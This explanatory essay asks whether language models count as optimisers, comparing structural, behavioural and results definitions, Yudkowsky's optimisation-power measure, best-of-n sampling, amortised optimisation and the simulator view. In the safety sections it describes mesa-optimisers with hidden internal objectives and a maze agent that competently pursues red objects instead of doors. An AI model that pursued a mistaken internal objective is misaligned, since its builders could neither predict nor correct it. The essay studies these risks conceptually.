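# Are Language Models Optimisers? Search, Planning and the Representation of States

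## What does it mean to call a language model an optimiser?

A language model, the kind of system that chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each small unit of text that could come next. An optimiser, in ordinary engineering use, is a procedure that looks for the best available solution to a problem, such as the shortest route or the strongest chess move. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, have often pictured the dangerous case as an optimiser that searches for whatever outcome ranks highest on some objective, including outcomes its builders never considered. They disagree about whether language models fit this picture, partly because they disagree about facts about the models and partly because "optimiser" has at least three meanings in the literature.

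### How a language model produces text

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes, tries a small sum on two models. Five apples cost $15. A shopper buys six apples and two oranges, pays with $50 and gets $20 in change. What does one orange cost? (The answer is $6.)

Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns the tokens into lists of numbers, transforms these layer by layer, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Each run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. Ordinary code outside the network then picks a token, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The code appends the token to the text and starts another forward pass on the longer text, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred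 forward passes.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the network over enormous amounts of existing text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to raise the probability of each token that really came next. The adjusting procedure, gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, then changes it slightly in that direction. A model with only this training is a base model. It has learned which text tends to follow which, and in a book of exercises one question tends to follow another. A base model may therefore continue the sum about oranges with more sums and never answer it, which Hanada gives as a reason for further training.

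Much of that further training is reinforcement learning. The model writes whole responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward (say 1 for "$6" and 0 for anything else), and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a shift of goal, from predicting the next token to maximising a cumulative value, though the arithmetic changes less than that suggests. In the simplest version, the parameters move along the average of R(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and R(x,y) is the reward. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the same as in next-token training. The differences are that the reward weights each response and that the responses now come from the model itself.

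In February 2025 Hanada asked ChatGPT for the price of an orange without any reasoning, and it answered $5. When asked to explain, it wrote out the price of an apple, the cost of six apples and the total spent, and reached $6. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and it helps because each written result becomes input for later forward passes. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one without being asked because it is a reasoning model, a language model trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before its answer. It found $6, checked the steps, then solved the problem again with algebra.

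Users usually use a language model through a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, stores results and calls tools such as a calculator or a web search. A claim that "the AI" optimises could therefore refer to a base model, a reasoning model, or either one with its harness, and evidence about one may not apply to another.

### Search, states and planning

Suppose a navigation program picks a driver's route from home to the station. The program needs a state, which is a description of the situation. Here, the state is the junction where the car is. The actions are the roads leading out of that junction. The transition model is a map, which gives the next junction for a given junction and road. The objective is to minimise travel time. The program generates candidate routes, adds up the minutes along each (14 by the high street, 11 by the ring road, 17 along the river) and chooses the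 ring road.

A program searches when it generates candidates, evaluates them against an objective and chooses among them. The search is also planning when each candidate is a sequence of actions and the program works out the states that sequence would lead to. A state has to contain enough information to predict the result of each action. In planning a car's route, the state might be just the junction the car has reached, but if the car is almost out of petrol, the state also has to include the fuel level.

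Suppose a neighbour has driven the ring road for ten years and makes every turn from habit. She takes the same route in the same eleven minutes, without comparing it with any others. An observer could watch both cars every morning for a year and see no difference. When roadworks close the ring road, the program switches to the high street, while a driver relying only on habit still drives to the barrier.

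### Three senses of "optimiser"

The structural sense concerns what happens inside a system. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser only if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The navigation program meets this definition, but the habit does not, even if they produce similar driving. Gradient descent also meets it, because it searches the possible parameter settings for one with a low error.

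Optimisation can then occur in two places. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimiser. If the trained network also searches for outputs that score high on an objective represented inside it, they call the network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa", meaning below, is the counterpart of "meta", meaning above) and its objective the mesa-objective. The term describes the algorithm the network carries out, not a second, smaller agent hidden in the network.

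The structural sense is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of an optimiser, and that a mesa-optimiser would be hard to recognise because researchers have limited ability to interpret neural networks. It is unclear, for instance, how many candidates a network must compare before the comparison counts as a search.

The behavioural sense defines an optimiser by what it does, whatever its mechanism. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and still does so when disturbed on the way. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from the guess 1.0 and repeatedly steps downhill on the function (x² − 2)². If someone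 overwrites the current guess with a 3 while the program is running, it still ends at 1.414. Billiard balls in motion show no such tendency, because a nudge to one ball changes where they come to rest.

Flint's definition covers many systems that do no search, including a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a growing tree. It also allows some systems to be more robust optimisers than others. For example, adding a robot that lifts the ball over obstacles makes the ball and valley a more robust optimising system. The definition applies to the whole system, including the thing that changes, so Flint thinks there is often no answer to which part does the optimising.

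In the results sense, optimisation is measured by the outcome. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by preference and counts those at least as good as the one that occurred. The smaller their share of all possible outcomes, the greater the optimisation power, which Yudkowsky expresses in bits. If one in a thousand possible drives reaches the station within eleven minutes, an eleven-minute drive is in the best thousandth, and its optimisation power is the same whether a program planned it or a habit produced it.

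Whether a system counts as an optimiser depends largely on where the ordering of outcomes comes from, because any outcome is the best possible one under some ordering chosen afterwards. *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, lists this problem among its hard cases. Yudkowsky guards against it by requiring that attributing preferences to a system shorten the description of what it will do, and that no simpler mechanical description be available. For example, we can predict the behaviour of a coin that always lands heads without attributing to it a preference for heads.

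### Four test cases

The three senses agree about a chess engine and come apart elsewhere.

| System | Structural: does it search internally? | Behavioural: does it reach a target despite disturbance? | Results: is the outcome improbably good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | Yes on the bare count; no with Yudkowsky's condition |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complete table of best chess moves | No | Yes | Yes |
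| Base model | Unsettled | Mostly no, unless the prompt sets a target | Depends on the ordering |

The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which credits Abram Demski with the idea. Filan uses it against definitions on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap meets such a definition, because water stays in the bottle when the cap is on and spills or evaporates when it is off. Yet the cap is only a rigid object of a certain shape, and, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, its designer did the searching. The cap also fails Flint's test, because escaped water does not tend to return and the capped bottle only stays within the configurations where it began.

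Yudkowsky's condition also excludes the cap, because "a rigid lid" is a simpler description than "a thing that wants the water inside". Filan was uneasy about relying on this and offered a harder case, the human liver. A liver is complicated, and without one its owner would soon stop earning money, but it would be odd to say that the liver optimises a bank balance. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argued that the "better than if it were absent" test also wrongly excludes genuine optimisers. A navigation program might have a backup ready to supply the same route if it breaks down. Deleting the first program would then not change the arrival time, even though that program did search.

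A chess engine is an optimiser on every count. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the strongest engines, including Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, search many possible sequences of moves and use a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. This search is explicit in the code. The engine tends towards a win from a wide range of positions, however the opponent replies, and random legal moves would seldom do as well.

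An enormous table that lists the best move for every legal position could replace the engine. Nobody has such a table for the whole game, but programs have built exact ones for endings with up to seven pieces by working backwards from checkmate. Playing from the table means looking up an entry, without generating or comparing candidate moves. Hubinger and colleagues state that a tabular model, one that stores a separate output for every input, will never be a mesa-optimiser. Yet the table plays as a perfect engine would. If someone shifts a piece in mid-game, the table has an entry for the new position too, so play still heads for a win if one is available. The table therefore meets Flint's criterion, and its results are as improbable as the engine's.

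The discussion under Yudkowsky's post ran into this problem. A program could by then play provably correct checkers, and one participant remarked that the argument seemed to imply checkers required no optimisation power, since a solution as deterministic as water running downhill was available. A reader objected that producing such a solution can still require optimisation. The first remark is about looking up a move in a table, and the second is about the computation that filled it. Later work distinguishes direct optimisation, which happens when a problem arrives, from amortised optimisation, which does the work in advance.

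Real systems can fall between the engine and the table. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network of 270 million parameters on about 15 billion of Stockfish's evaluations. Without searching over future move sequences, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. A stored table cannot account for this, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were absent from the training data. However, the player still searches one move deep, since it runs the network on each legal move, about thirty in a typical position, and picks the one with the highest predicted value. Its playing strength doesn't show whether anything like a deeper search takes place inside the forward pass.

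A base model raises the same question, but without an explicit score to refer to. Nothing in its design compares whole candidate sentences, and the sampling code samples each token from a probability distribution instead of searching for the best one. Training could still have produced an internal search. Hanada notes that a mesa-optimiser can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, including motives. Both argue that internal search could arise, but evidence that it has must come from inside the networks.

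Behaviourally, a base model looks more like the billiard table than the chess engine. If the opening words change, the text goes somewhere else and shows no tendency to come back. But a prompt can make a model behave more like the chess engine. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had some instruction training on top of next-token prediction, by giving it the record of each game in standard notation. It reached a rating of 1755 against chess programs. A text predictor can therefore steer towards winning positions, at least to a club player's standard, when its prompt is a half-finished game, though it would not do so when its prompt is a half-finished recipe. The prompt is part of the system being tested, so a judgement about the model is incomplete without it.

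How good a language model's results are depends on how we rank them. According to Hanada, GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, answered only about 4% of one set of factual questions correctly, but even its wrong answers tended to be of the right kind, such as a person's name for a "who" question. These answers rank low for truth but extremely high for resemblance to human writing, since almost every random string of tokens is gibberish.

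Two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement of a base model and still disagree about whether it is an optimiser. One says no because there is no evidence that it searches internally, while the other says yes because its output is so good. More experiments would not settle the disagreement until the researchers said which sense of "optimiser" they meant.

### Why AI safety researchers care

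The structural sense matters most for predicting what a system will do in situations its training did not cover. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. Throughout training, the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. An agent that runs its own search with a slightly wrong objective can pursue that objective competently, which is more dangerous than breaking down. The search might also arise without anyone intending it. Filan wanted a definition that people could check against a system's code, because testing the system's behaviour means running it while that behaviour is still in doubt.

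The behavioural and results senses concern the harm itself, because a system that reliably pushed the world towards a bad outcome would be dangerous whatever its internal workings. A table of best moves, for example, beats an opponent as surely as an engine that searches for them. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, but they add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Proof that a language model contained no internal search would reduce the concern about hidden objectives but not remove it.

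## How is optimisation power measured, and what does a language model score?

In the results sense of "optimiser", a language model's score for a single text can be over a thousand bits or close to zero, depending on what the text is compared with. This sense is therefore harder to apply than one might expect, since having a numerical score should make it the easiest of the three.

### From a share of outcomes to bits

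Yudkowsky's measure uses a logarithm to turn the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved into bits:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a system achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0. Each extra bit halves the share. In a slightly earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky equates 20 bits with hitting a one-in-a-million target. Scores on unrelated problems add up. A system that hits a one-in-16 target (4 bits) and a separate one-in-64 target (6 bits) has hit a one-in-1,024 target overall (10 bits).

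The formula needs an ordering, which ranks the outcomes, and an outcome space, which lists everything that could have happened. It also needs a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without the system. Counting outcomes is the special case in which the baseline makes them all equally likely. In general, the optimisation power of an outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

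where P is the probability under the baseline. If the two best of the eight outcomes would have come up half the time anyway, achieving the second best scores only 1 bit.

An outcome can also score well by luck. No outcome scores below zero, so picking one of the eight at random averages 1.09 bits. A lottery ticket that wins at odds of one in ten million scores 23 bits, even if buying it was a bad plan. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggests rating the plan instead, by the fraction of possible plans with an equal or higher expected utility (the value of each result, weighted by its probability). This requires knowing the probabilities or repeating the measurement many times. Repetition is easy with a language model, so it makes sense to average its score over many draws.

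### One text against two baselines

There are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, or about 2^1561. If a writer has eight acceptable choices for each token, 2^300 of these texts are fluent. If the ordering ranks all fluent texts equally and above all others, and the baseline makes every string of tokens equally likely, then fluent texts make up 2^300 ÷ 2^1561 of the probability, and each one scores about 1,261 bits.

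The figure of 2^300 is a guess, but compression measurements give a rough check on it. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest for very compact language models, reports that the contest's baseline model needed 1.22 bits to encode each byte of text. With its vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, each token covers about 3.7 bytes, so the model needed about 4.5 bits per token, or 453 bits for 100 tokens. If there were 2^453 fluent texts, the score would fall to 1,108 bits. A stronger model would need fewer bits per byte, which would lower the count, but a 50,000-token vocabulary would have somewhat longer tokens, which would raise it. Even if the guess is too low by a factor of 2^150, the score still exceeds a thousand bits.

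The baseline can instead be the model's own distribution, meaning the texts it would write anyway for the same prompt, and the ordering can be a finer one without ties, such as how clearly each text explains photosynthesis. If we draw one text, the probability that another draw would be at least as good is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, just as a runner picked at random from a race is equally likely to have finished in any position. The average of −log₂ of this probability is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

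Measured against its own distribution, any model averages 1.44 bits under any ordering without ties, whether it writes superb explanations or emits random tokens. Ties lower the average. If the ordering ranks texts only by whether they are fluent, and the model always writes fluently, every text scores 0.

We can therefore correctly say that a language model has no optimisation power when we compare a sample of its output with other samples from the same model, and that it has enormous optimisation power when we compare the same sample with random strings.

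People often measure from a third baseline, what is obvious to a human, without noticing it. Yudkowsky points out that a solution which takes a person no apparent effort seems probable to them, and so unimpressive. In 2008 he gave this as one reason why people said that AI had made no progress. Similarly, a fluent paragraph scores about 0 for fluency against a baseline of competent human writing.

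Changing the outcome space can also change the score of the same text. If engineers doubled a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens by adding junk tokens that the model never used, the number of possible 100-token texts would rise by a factor of 2^100, and the same fluent text would score 100 bits more. Length matters too, since under the same assumptions a text of 200 tokens scores twice as much as one of 100. A comparison between two language models therefore needs a common length and a common set of possible texts.

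### Choosing the best of several drafts

Selecting among a model's drafts can add bits of optimisation power, measured against the model's own distribution. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n texts from the model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is about the simplest form of search. Tree search guided by a model is more elaborate because it can drop weak drafts before they are finished.

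The best of n drafts scores H(n)/ln 2 bits on average, where H(n) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For each draft, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that another draw would be at least as good follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The largest of n such values averages H(n), and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. H(16) is about 3.38, so the best of sixteen drafts averages 4.88 bits.

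| Drafts | Average score of the best one, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 3.01 |
| 16 | 4.88 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.76 |

After the first few drafts, each doubling of their number adds about one bit. The language model writes a fluent text, which scores 1,261 bits, on its first attempt. A program that selected among random strings would need about 2^1260 of them to reach that score, far more than any possible computer could generate.

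Research on language models usually describes best-of-n sampling with two other quantities. The first is the probability that the chosen draft beats a fresh draw, which *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows is n/(n+1), or 94% for n = 16. The fresh draw wins only if it is the best of all n + 1 texts. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 2.6 bits for n = 16.

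KL divergence gives a single draw 0 bits instead of 1.44, so it doesn't reward chance. However, it ignores whether the results got better or worse. A program that kept the worst of sixteen drafts would get 2.6 bits, the same as one that kept the best, whereas Yudkowsky's measure would give it an average of 0.09.

The KL formula gives only an upper bound on the true divergence when a model has a limited set of possible answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit as n rises. This happens with a model that has two equally likely answers, because more drafts cannot improve the result once the better answer has appeared. *BoNBoN Alignment* notes that for long texts, each response is so improbable that the bound is almost exact.

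Training can have much the same effect as selection. Developers who apply reinforcement learning to a language model often limit how far it may drift from the original. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, the trained model's distribution approaches that of best-of-n sampling from the original as texts get longer. The equivalent n grows exponentially with length, as exp(mδ) for about m tokens and a fixed δ. With δ = 0.1 and 100 tokens, n would be about 22,000, although the theorem guarantees a close match only as text length approaches infinity.

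A single draft from the trained model can therefore be as good as the best of thousands of drafts from the original model, and it scores as highly as that best draft when measured against the original model's distribution. A draft still averages 1.44 bits against the trained model's own distribution, because that baseline already includes the improvement.

### Difficulty, value and cost

In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that the measure records how hard an outcome is to find by chance but not how good it is. He imagined an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and argued that such an AI is nothing to fear. One reply in the discussion attributed this gap to the problem being solved. If solutions have values from 0 to 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99, one bit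 of optimisation power is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This explains the gap, but Armstrong's point still holds, since anyone worried about harm needs to know the value of the outcome as well as the number of bits.

A high score also doesn't show that the system did anything sophisticated, because a solution that is hard to find by chance may be easy to compute. Another participant compared subtraction with satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Suppose that only one 64-bit number solves a subtraction and only one setting of 64 variables satisfies a formula. A random guess has a one-in-2^64 chance of being right in either case, so both solutions score 64 bits. But a pocket calculator can do the subtraction, while nobody knows a method that solves every satisfiability problem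 efficiently.

The formula contains no term for time, memory or energy. A commenter under *Optimization* pointed out that the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best, if resources are free. The dispute continued under Armstrong's post, where a defender of the measure replied that it scores the outcome actually achieved, so a program that is still searching when its time runs out scores nothing. The critic largely accepted this but insisted that someone must specify the limits, because exhaustive search gets different scores after ten minutes and after ten years. The defender answered by attaching the score to a whole system, including its code, hardware and available power. For a language model, that system includes the number of drafts it may write and whatever chooses between them.

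In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky himself corrects the measure by dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and he proposes the result as a measure of intelligence. By this measure natural selection is powerful but unintelligent, because it works through an ecosystem of millions of species and uses far more time and material than human engineers do.

Dividing the score by the number of drafts works badly for best-of-n sampling. It gives 1.44 bits per draft for one draft, 0.30 for sixteen and about 0.01 for 1,024, so the ratio is highest when there is no selection at all. Subtracting the 1.44 bits due to chance moves the peak to three drafts, but that peak merely results from the formula and is no reason to prefer three. Reporting the score at several budgets, as the table of drafts does, is more informative.

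It is also unclear which resources to count. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was a one-time expense for its programmers, but it had to search afresh in every game. Similarly, developers pay to train a language model once, but each forward pass uses additional compute.

### Does the baseline describe the world or the observer?

Some critics object to using any baseline. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, one participant complained that the measure depends on what the observer knows. Someone who writes an optimisation algorithm can predict its result and so finds it unsurprising, but it would be odd if that meant the algorithm was no longer optimising. A defender of the measure replied that the baseline represents what would be likely without an optimiser, which the programmer can work out as well as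 anyone. The defender added that the formula measures how much optimisation occurred without defining optimisation, much as length measures an object without defining "object".

Another participant imagined two buttons, one that brings about the possible world that the presser ranks highest and one that delivers a taco. Both take the same effort to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. Similarly, when a language model writes a few tokens to call a chess engine, the quality of the resulting move depends little on how difficult the call was.

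A baseline could account for the surroundings. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a baseline that made tacos rarer in deserts would give more bits for finding one there. The participant objected that choosing this baseline is the whole problem, since it already requires knowing which tasks are hard. This is a serious difficulty if the aim is a single score that depends only on the system, but it matters less for comparisons that all use the same stated baseline, such as one named model's drafts for one set of prompts.

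A large score is also weaker evidence of an optimiser than it looks. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the outcome is with an optimiser than without one. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* described a case where any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though a random process would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts. For fluent text, the 1,261 bits rule out random typing, but a program that copied sentences from a book would score just as high.

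### Measures that use the size of the difference

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes, not how much better one is than another, so it can give the worse of two actions a higher score. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 9 and 10 and are equally likely by default. One action guarantees the 9, and the other gives an even chance of the 0 or the 10. Their expected utilities are 9 and 5, but the measure averages 0.58 bits for the first action and 0.79 for the second.

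MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that takes account of utilities and stays the same if every utility is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same constant added to it. They required the second property because the unit and zero point of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. The table applies five proposals to an action that secures the 10. In it, p(x) is the default probability of outcome x, u(x) is its utility, and U(p) and U(a) are the expected utilities by default and after the action.

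| Proposal | Formula | Score for securing the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Average of −log₂ P(at least as good as x) | 1.58 bits |
| Utility-weighted share | −log₂ of the share of Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − lowest u) that comes from outcomes at least as good as x | 0.93 bits |
| Wentworth | Average of log₂ q(x), where q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Σ 2^u(x′) | 3.67 bits more than the default |
| Altair | (U(a) − U(p)) ÷ absolute value of U(p) | 0.58 |
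| Garrabrant | Smallest KL divergence D(p‖p′) over distributions p′ with U(p′) ≥ U(a) | Infinite |

The utility-weighted share, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel considered themselves, is the fraction of the default expected utility above the minimum that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Its defect is that the minimum can be set by an outcome that cannot occur, so adding an imaginary outcome with a utility of minus one million changes every score. They say that such additions can make the score arbitrarily low, but under the formula as they state it, the score for securing the 10 rises from 0.93 to 1.58 bits. This is because all the real outcomes are almost equally good compared with the imaginary one, so the measure approaches Yudkowsky's.

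The researcher John Wentworth converts a utility function into a probability distribution that gives higher probability to outcomes with higher utility. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome with a code built for that distribution. The equivalence is exact, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel point out that one extra bit is just one extra unit of utility. Getting an outcome worth £10 instead of one worth £9 therefore gains 1 bit if utility is measured in pounds and 100 bits if it is measured in pence.

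Alex Altair tried to define optimisation through the rate at which expected utility changes. The version in the table measures the gain relative to the starting level, so the score doesn't depend on the unit of utility but still depends on where zero is set. Adding 100 to all three utilities lowers the score from 0.58 to 0.03, even though the choice is the same.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel later proved that this search can find little beyond expected utility itself. They required a measure to vary continuously, not to depend on the unit or zero point of utility, to be zero when expected utility is unchanged, and to rise whenever expected utility rises. They also required the score of a gamble to be the average of the scores of its outcomes. Any measure that meets these conditions is expected utility with a particular choice of unit and zero point.

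Scott Garrabrant's proposal does not average. It measures the smallest change to the default distribution that would do at least as well as the action did, so wasted effort adds nothing to the score. The formula uses KL divergence in the direction that becomes infinite whenever the new distribution rules out an outcome the default allowed. An action that guarantees the 10 rules out the 0 and the 9, so its score is infinite.

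Orderings also cause a problem when a task takes many steps. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that an ordering alone offers no natural way to combine the ranks of successive states. Adding or averaging ranks is not justified, so the evaluator can only pick one rank, such as the lowest or the median, and that choice is arbitrary. A language model that spends three hours repairing a program passes through hundreds of states, and its score would depend on which of them the evaluator counted.

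### What ordering could a base model have?

Every score so far relied on an ordering of outcomes that somebody supplied. Choosing an ordering is easy for a chess engine because its code contains one, but a base model has several candidates and none fits well.

The first ordering ranks texts by the probability the model gives them. This lets us bound the score without guessing how many texts are fluent. If the model gives a text a probability of 2^−300, at most 2^300 texts can be at least as probable, because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The text therefore scores at least 1,261 bits against random strings. However, this ordering comes from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A model that samples its tokens also does not behave as though it were pursuing the ordering. A system that pursued it would write the most probable text every time, while sampling produces that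 text only with the probability the model gives it.

The second candidate is accurate prediction, which training rewards. Accuracy is measured by comparing predictions with text that already exists. When a model writes a new text, there is no true next token to compare with, so accuracy cannot be used to rank new texts. It can be used to rank the networks that training might have produced, and a score on that ordering measures the result of training.

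The third candidate, fluency, does not meet Yudkowsky's conditions for attributing a preference. One condition is that stating the preference must shorten the description of what the system does. An ordering made up afterwards to rank the observed text above all others fails this condition. It gives the text the maximum score of 1,561 bits, but stating the ordering also takes 1,561 bits, because it means specifying the text. "It prefers fluent English" does much better, because it shortens the description of every text the model writes. But "it imitates English text" shortens the description just as much without mentioning a preference, so Yudkowsky's further condition, which ruled out the coin that always lands heads, rules out this preference too.

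The last candidate is an ordering that depends on the prompt, such as winning when the prompt is a half-finished chess game. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, gives a way to test such claims by measuring how well a system's decisions can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising a given utility function. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, does not require counting better outcomes. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct would probably get a positive score for winning at chess, since it played well enough for a rating of 1755.

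Such a preference lasts only as long as the prompt does. A commenter under *Optimization* objected that almost any behaviour could count as optimising some preference. Yudkowsky answered that the things people usefully call optimisers have preferences that stay stable for longer than it takes to observe them. A chess engine steers towards the same result in every game, but a base model that has just steered towards checkmate will continue a recipe just as readily. We can't infer from its chess score what, if anything, it would steer towards when continuing the recipe.

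## Does the optimisation come from the model or from outside it?

When a base model continues a half-finished chess game well, it draws on two things from outside itself. Its training text contains good moves that human players found by searching, and the prompt makes chess the subject. Developers and users can change both. An optimisation target stored inside the network would be harder to find and would remain after the prompt changed. So it matters for safety how much of the optimisation behind a language model's results comes from the model itself.

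### Direct and amortised optimisation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge took the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation from statistics and applied it to AI safety in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Let x be the problem that has arrived, y a possible answer and L(x, y) the loss, a number that is lower for better answers. Direct optimisation computes

y* = argmin_y L(x, y),

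where argmin_y means "the y that makes the following quantity smallest". A chess engine does roughly this before each move.

Amortised optimisation starts from a collection of problems that already have good answers. Training adjusts the parameters φ of a function f until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible:

φ* = argmin_φ (average of ℓ(y*, f_φ(x)) over the collection),

where ℓ measures the mismatch between the known answer y* and the function's output. From then on, the system answers a new problem x by computing f(x) once with the parameters φ*. Training is expensive, but its cost is spread over every later use, which is why the method is called amortised.

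Square roots show the difference between direct and amortised optimisers. To find the square root of a, a direct optimiser searches for the y that minimises (y² − a)². An amortised optimiser might instead learn by fitting a straight line to three solved examples, √1 = 1, √4 = 2 and √9 = 3. The best fit is y = 0.857 + 0.245a. For a = 6 this gives 2.33, close to the true value of 2.45, but for a = 100 it gives 25.3, and the true value is 10. The direct optimiser may need more steps for 100 than for 6, but it gets both right.

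More computing power would not correct the line, because it is already the best line for those three examples. Millidge generalises this by imagining infinite compute. A direct optimiser would find the optimal solution, while an amortised optimiser would reach the Bayes-optimal posterior, the best probability distribution over answers that anyone could infer from the training data. He applies this to the idea of asking a future version of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, for a textbook from 2100 on how to make AI safe. The training text contains no such book, but it does contain people's speculation about the solution, so a better predictor would produce text closer to that speculation.

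An amortised optimiser can still be very strong if it learns from strong examples. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, for instance, is strong because it learned from the results of Stockfish's deep searches.

A base model fits the amortised description easily, because its training text supplies the correct next token at every step. Reinforcement learning fits less obviously, because nobody supplies an ideal response to copy. Millidge still counts its most common forms as amortised, because the reward only determines how training changes the parameters. After training, the network generalises from behaviour that earned reward during training rather than calculating which response would earn the most now. If he is right, a model trained this way should sometimes repeat a learned behaviour in a situation where it no longer works.

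Millidge infers that direct and amortised optimisers have different safety properties. With enough compute, a direct optimiser can behave in ways unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends entirely on its objective. An amortised optimiser should stay close to the behaviour in its training data, and more compute should bring diminishing returns instead of sudden jumps. Its developers can influence it through the choice of data as well as the reward. If the data make dangerous behaviour unlikely, better training should even make the system safer. The main risk is then that it generalises wrongly to new situations.

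These inferences fail if the system also contains a direct optimiser. Millidge expects powerful AI to be a hybrid of direct and amortised optimisation, mostly amortised. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined the two, using a trained network to select promising moves and a search to evaluate them. He also allows that amortised training might produce a direct optimiser inside the network, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, though he thinks the fixed length of a forward pass makes a powerful one hard to build.

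### Simulators and predictors

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI safety writers in the 2010s debated which of three designs was safest. An agent pursues a goal without further human intervention, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle answers questions. In September 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus argued that GPT was none of these and proposed calling it a simulator.

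On this view, a base model has no goal of its own, and the prompt selects what it imitates. The model resembles the laws of physics, which determine what happens next in any situation without favouring anything in it. Suppose a prompt opens a story in which a detective hunts a thief. The model continues both characters, and each schemes against the other. Neither character's goal can be the model's, since the model would write the opposing character's schemes equally well a sentence later. If the scene changes to a weather report, both characters disappear and nothing steers the text back to them.

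Supporters also appeal to how next-token training works. The network predicts text that people have already written, so its predictions cannot affect what comes next. A tendency to steer text towards easy, repetitive sentences would therefore not improve the network's score in training, so there is no particular reason to expect a base model to have one, even though training rewards accurate prediction.

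Yudkowsky replied that GPTs are predictors rather than imitators or simulators, and that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The page's author only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that has read "8,633" must factorise it to predict the rest, and nobody knows a practical way to do this for primes hundreds of digits long. Similarly, a scientist writes a results section by recording what the experiment showed, while a model predicting that section has to forecast the results. The training task can therefore require more than human ability. A network that predicted human errors perfectly would not be prone to those errors itself.

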